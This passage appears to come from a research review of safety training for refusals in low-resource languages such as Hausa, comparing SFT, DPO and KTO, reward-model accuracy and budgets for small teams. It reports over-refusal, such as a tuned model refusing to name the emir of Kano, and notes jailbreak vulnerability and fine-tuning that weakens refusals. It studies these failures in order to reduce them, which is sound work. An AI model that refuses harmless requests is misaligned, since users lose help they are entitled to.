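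This may help explain why Gemma 2's refusals hold up better across languages. In the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 refused 70.3% of harmful requests, compared with 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. But three models are too few to establish a link, and Gemma may simply be better at these languages.

The overlap also makes refusals harder to adjust. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced some of the Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, the share of lines written in Vietnamese barely changed in Llama, fell by 5 percentage points in Gemma, and fell by 61 points in Qwen. Qwen's rate of harmful answers fell by only 4 points.

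## Training experiments that try to close the gap

A team can train a model to give better refusals in Hausa or Javanese, much as the original developers did in English. The team may also need to repair the model's original refusals, because teaching the model the language could have weakened them.

### Whether adaptation weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can make a safety-tuned model less safe even when all the new data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both complied with harmful requests more often after training on school maths problems, film reviews or computer code. The study treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

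Training on ordinary harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness score of 1.01 before such training and 1.00 afterwards. But the training lasted only 250 steps and changed only the small set of weights that LoRA adds, and teaching a model a language usually takes much more than that.

None of those experiments taught a model a language. In the closest study, according to Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that training on new or invented languages weakened refusals even when the data was harmless. Uncontrolled comparisons of finished models gave mixed results. Sahabat-AI was less safe than Gemma 2 in Indonesian, but AfriqueQwen3.5 4B was safer than Qwen3.5 4B in African languages.

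A controlled test would send a model the same requests in, say, Hausa and English, before and after training it on Hausa text. Comparing the English answers would show whether the training had damaged the model's refusals. A change in the Hausa answers could also come from the model understanding more of the requests.

### Ten thousand Hausa examples

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, published in October 2026, describes an attempt to train refusals in Hausa. The researchers started from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of about 70,000 prompts, each with two answers labelled for safety. They dropped four categories, including privacy violations and white-collar crime, because they considered them irrelevant to Hausa speakers. This is questionable, since AfriGuard's categories include the misuse of personal data.

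Google Translate translated 10,000 examples. People then edited 3,000 of the translations to correct grammar, restore harmful meaning that the translation had softened, adjust formality and replace Western settings with local ones. The other 7,000 were not edited.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B with SFT on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000 examples, then applied DPO to each. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. In the last column, a high-quality answer earns full credit and a medium-quality answer earns half credit.

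| Model | Harmful prompts "refused" | Harmless prompts "refused" | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT, corrected data | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| SFT, all data | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| SFT and DPO, corrected data | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

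The researchers point out that the untuned model's perfect score is misleading. Gemini could label an answer only safe or unsafe, so nonsense counted as a refusal. Gemini also rated 96.2% of the untuned model's "refusals" as low quality. In one example, the model responded to a request about shoplifting by describing the shop. With only these two labels, Dahir's 25% refusal rate for this model in Somali would have been 96%, because most of the other answers were unclear.

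SFT made the refusals more fluent because it raises the probability of every word in the example answers, which trains the model to write Hausa. It also caused over-refusal. After SFT on the corrected data, the model refused to name the emir of Kano. The training data covers six groups of harm, and the paper doesn't describe any ordinary questions in it. A model that sees mostly refusals in Hausa can learn to refuse Hausa prompts in general.

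The larger set reduced over-refusal from 40.5% to 24.5%, which the researchers attribute to its more varied language. The machine-translated examples may also have contributed because, according to the paper, each had two safe answers. Prompts like that are probably milder, and more of the answers may have been helpful. The researchers didn't train a model on 3,000 uncorrected examples, so the study can't show how much the human editing helped.

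DPO has a different weakness. Its formula, given in the first section, depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose training makes a fluent refusal 10 times less likely and the rejected answer 1,000 times less likely. The bracket in the formula is then

$$\log\frac{1}{10} - \log\frac{1}{1000} = \log 100 \approx 4.6$$

This counts as progress even though the model has become less likely to write the refusal. DPO also learns little from pairs in which both answers are safe, which would explain why the extra 7,000 examples hardly changed its results.

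The researchers conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when, but the DPO results look more like a return to the untuned model. All of the DPO scores in the table are within about two points of the untuned model's, and in the published examples the DPO models often repeat its mistakes, including answering a Hausa question in Chinese. The researchers may have trained or tested the DPO models without loading the weights that LoRA added during SFT, which would produce results much like these. The published information isn't enough to confirm or rule this out, but the possibility is a reason not to reject DPO for Hausa on this evidence.

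The scoring has other problems. The "Refused" column for harmless prompts counts any unhelpful non-answer, so it mixes over-refusal with confusion. The untuned model's 9.6% can't come from 200 prompts, since that would mean 19.2 refusals. Gemini was the only judge, and it gave a high rating to a refusal that advises the user, in Hausa, to avoid "something good". The table leaves out the trained models' language scores on harmless prompts because the researchers mark them as awaiting confirmation.

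### AfriGuard's training data

Azime and colleagues trained models on 46,306 examples that paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. This should make over-refusal less likely than in the Hausa experiment, because the model has to learn to tell the two kinds of request apart. The human-checked training set contains only about 9,600 prompts in African languages, so most of the examples were probably in English.

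They compared two formats. In plain SFT, the model learns to go straight from a request to an answer. In structured SFT, it first labels the request safe or unsafe, then names the type of harm, then answers. The results depended on the model:

| Model and training | Labelling requests safe or unsafe (F1) | Naming the type of harm | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Earth, plain | 75.5 → 86.8 in African languages | Better | Better |
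| Tiny Aya Earth, structured | 75.5 → 86.4 in African languages | Not better | Better |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, plain | 41.8 → 82.0 in English, the main gain | Worse | Better |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, structured | Modest gain | Better | Worse, even in English |

Where answers improved, proper refusals or redirections replaced garbled replies, a change that the Hausa study's safe-or-unsafe label couldn't detect. Plain SFT was the safer choice here, even though structured training makes the model identify the danger before answering. The labelling test may be unfair to the structured AfriqueQwen, which tended to begin with a formatting tag when the test expected the word "safe" or "unsafe".

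As with AfriGuard's small guard models, the training and test requests came from the same process, so a developer would probably see smaller gains in practice.

### How much local-language data training needs

Training on English data can make a model much safer in another language if the model already knows that language well. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* removed the refusals from two safety-tuned models and then used DPO to restore them. The table shows average harmful compliance in the lower-resource languages of a 12-language European test.

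| Version | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO on 2,889 English examples | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| DPO on 34,668 examples in all 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

After training on English alone, the first model was safer than the version its makers had released. The second model did much better when trained on all 12 languages. These results are encouraging for Spanish and Portuguese, which were both among the test's high-resource languages. They are less relevant to Hausa or Quechua, which have far less text than the lower-resource languages of Europe. The models had also already been safety-tuned, so DPO may have restored refusals they had learned before rather than taught them new ones.

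*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that training only on high-resource languages consistently did worse than adding data in the target languages, on two benchmarks and with both models tested. Over-refusal stayed close to the original models' level. The study concludes that models can't reliably apply what they learn from high-resource data to other languages without some examples in those languages.

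Those examples don't all have to be original. *How I Aligned Your Model* produced multilingual safety data from templates. After training on this data, the refusal rate for harmless Amharic requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 14.3% to zero in Apertus, a Swiss open model, and from 25.0% to zero in Llama. This over-refusal also fell in languages left out of the training, such as Basque, where Llama's rate dropped from 22.0% to 4.9%. A lower over-refusal rate is an improvement only if the model still refuses harmful requests, so a team copying the method would need to measure both.

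### Three cheaper methods

Researchers have tried to reduce the amount of data in different ways. Lemofouet and colleagues summarize three of them.

Selective translation aims to improve translated data so that a model needs less of it. Paul and colleagues (2025) had a large Llama model translate preference data into Hindi while leaving code, formulas and web links intact, since ordinary translation software tends to corrupt them. They filtered out poor translations and then applied SFT and DPO. A model trained on 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as one trained on 200,000 unfiltered ones. "Selective" seems to refer to which parts of a text get translated, although the Hausa study describes the method as translating only high-risk safety examples. The filtered Hindi set is still four times the size of the Hausa collection, and Hindi has much better translation software than Twi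 or Wolof.

Bu and colleagues (2026) use a consistency loss, an extra term in training that penalizes a model for representing the same request differently in different languages. A simple version would be

$$1 - \cos(h_{\text{English}}, h_{\text{Swahili}})$$

where each $h$ is the model's hidden state for the request in one language. The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, so the penalty is then zero. If the cosine were 0.2, the penalty would be 0.8, and training would push the states together so that the Swahili request triggers the refusal the model learned in English. The method needs translated requests but no example answers in the target language. The Hausa study reports that it carried safety behaviour from English to Swahili and Yoruba, and the review reports better transfer across languages, but neither gives a rate. The method presumably works less well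 where the model barely understands the request, and it doesn't directly teach a model to write a refusal in fluent Yoruba.

Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason briefly before making a safety decision, using only 1,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the task, reinforcement learning encouraged longer and more varied reasoning, and a final stage made the reasoning consistent across languages. The model beat larger classifiers, though the review doesn't name the languages tested. The Hausa study describes the method as reasoning before a refusal, but according to the review the result is a guard model, which wouldn't improve a chatbot's own refusals.

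A fourth method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), may suit small teams better than DPO because it learns from single answers marked good or bad, so they don't have to find or write matching pairs. Lim and colleagues (2025) combined it with SFT for Singlish and cut toxic output by 99%, according to the same review. But Singlish is close to English, and the model probably understood it well from the start.

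### The claim that reward models only guess

RLHF uses a reward model to score answers. Researchers test reward models by counting how often they score the better of two answers higher, so guessing would get 50%. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 207 studies, reports that reward models reach only 49–50% in low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues argue that this makes safety training after pretraining "structurally ineffective" in those languages, and that developers should add safety during pretraining.

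The 49–50% comes from *The Language Barrier*, which in 2024 tested two versions of one reward model, built from Llama 2 7B and trained on machine-translated data. The first version's accuracy averaged 49.4% in five low-resource languages, including Hausa and Igbo, and 63.3% in high-resource languages. The second, which had extra training data, averaged 49.9% and 65.9%. Results from one weak model can't support the review's statement that reward models fail "regardless of model scale". Bad translation could also explain part of the failure, since no model can pick the better answer if translation has garbled both.

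*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which the review also cites, reports much better results. It tested reward models in 23 languages, and the ten best averaged 68% to 84%. Gemma 2 9B, which developers can run themselves, scored 76.6% in Indonesian and 76.8% in Vietnamese. On safety questions, the ten models scored about six points lower on average than in English. *mR3* (2025) reports an average of 85.0% for a newer multilingual model with 14 billion parameters, on tests that include one in Indonesian. The evidence for Southeast Asia's national languages is fairly good, but M-RewardBench doesn't cover Hausa, Yoruba or Swahili, so reward models may still do badly in those.

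The review reports that RLHF across languages brings only a 2.4% improvement in low-resource languages, and attributes the figure to a 2024 paper by Dang and colleagues. The same figure appears in *The Language Barrier*, where RLHF lowered the harmful rate from 80.4% to 78.0%. SFT lowered it more, to 70.6%. But this rate excludes irrelevant answers, which made up about three-quarters of the total. As a share of all requests, harmful answers stayed at roughly 20% after SFT, while refusals rose from about 5% to 8% (both calculated from the published averages).

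The review's table of training methods also repeats an arithmetic mistake from the original. It lists a 23-point improvement for SFT in high-resource languages, but the harmful rate fell from 77.4% to 57.4%, which is 20 points. All three high-resource gains seem to have been calculated from the low-resource starting figure by mistake, which makes the gap between the groups look three points wider than it was.

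*Aya Model* (2024) reports a 78–89% reduction in harm from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) done after pretraining, although the case for pretraining rests on this result. The researchers gave an early version of the model a safety instruction in each language, collected its refusals, and then trained the model to refuse the same way without the instruction. This took 1,360 prompts per language, many of them machine-translated. Human raters found that the share of harmful answers to 120 test prompts fell from 89–90% to 4–11% in English, Arabic and Hindi. With GPT-4 as the judge, there were also large reductions in eight other languages, including Thai and Zulu. General ability fell by 0.2 to 3.2 points, and raters found the refusals repetitive and too apologetic.

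This is evidence against the review's main claim. Aya's multilingual pretraining may have made the SFT work better, but the refusals came after pretraining. Among these studies, only *The Language Barrier* compares pretraining directly. Its Llama 2 model with extra multilingual pretraining had a harmful rate 2.4 points lower after the same SFT than the model without it. More pretraining text would probably help with comprehension, but that is different from adding safety during pretraining, which neither study tested.

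Lucas and colleagues also tested guard models on 50 dialects of English. Training on the dialects cut the average accuracy gap from 15.7 points to at most 0.2, although the guards still missed more harm in six dialects. The result mainly shows how much later training can fix, though they take the remaining difference as support for their theory. They acknowledge that their key figures come mostly from one study and need independent replication. The review's opening example also needs checking, because it describes GPT-5's behaviour in Javanese but cites a paper that predates GPT-5.

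Even if reward models did only guess in Hausa, SFT and DPO would still be available, because neither uses a separate reward model.

### What a small team could afford

The easiest option is the classifier that Aziz and colleagues used to increase refusals without retraining. Calibrating on high-resource languages alone improved the balance between proper refusals and over-refusal for Qwen and Gemma, but Llama benefited from examples in the target language. A team could try this in a few days, though it wouldn't help people who download only the weights.

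Training data will probably cost more than computing. Azime and colleagues trained each model on a single high-end graphics processor, and the Hausa study used two. Teams can rent these processors. Akinode and colleagues paid speakers $0.50 per prompt. At that rate, correcting 1,360 prompts and one answer to each would cost $1,360, and correcting the Hausa study's 3,000 prompts and two answers to each would cost $4,500. Both figures are likely to be low because answers take longer to correct than prompts.

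Aya's method is a sensible starting point for a team like Sunbird's. A model that writes the language reasonably well can draft refusals, and speakers can correct them. The team should add a similar number of harmless requests on the same subjects, with helpful answers, to avoid the over-refusal seen in Hausa. It should also discard ambiguous refusals. In one experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, copying unfiltered refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini made models up to 16.6 percentage points more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The team can try DPO or KTO later if speakers find that the model still refuses too much or too little.

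To see what the training did, the team needs to test the original model, the model after language training and the model after safety training. Three native speakers should label each answer, counting deflections separately, as in the human check by Akinode and colleagues. Testing 100 harmful and 50 harmless requests in both English and the local language would give 900 answers across the three models. At that study's rate of $0.20 per label, the labelling would cost $540.

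The speakers shouldn't know which version produced an answer, and they should also mark whether it is fluent and, for harmless requests, correct. Someone who didn't work on the training data should write the test requests, so that the model can't pass just because their style matches that data. The team should repeat the test on any compressed copy it publishes for cheaper hardware.
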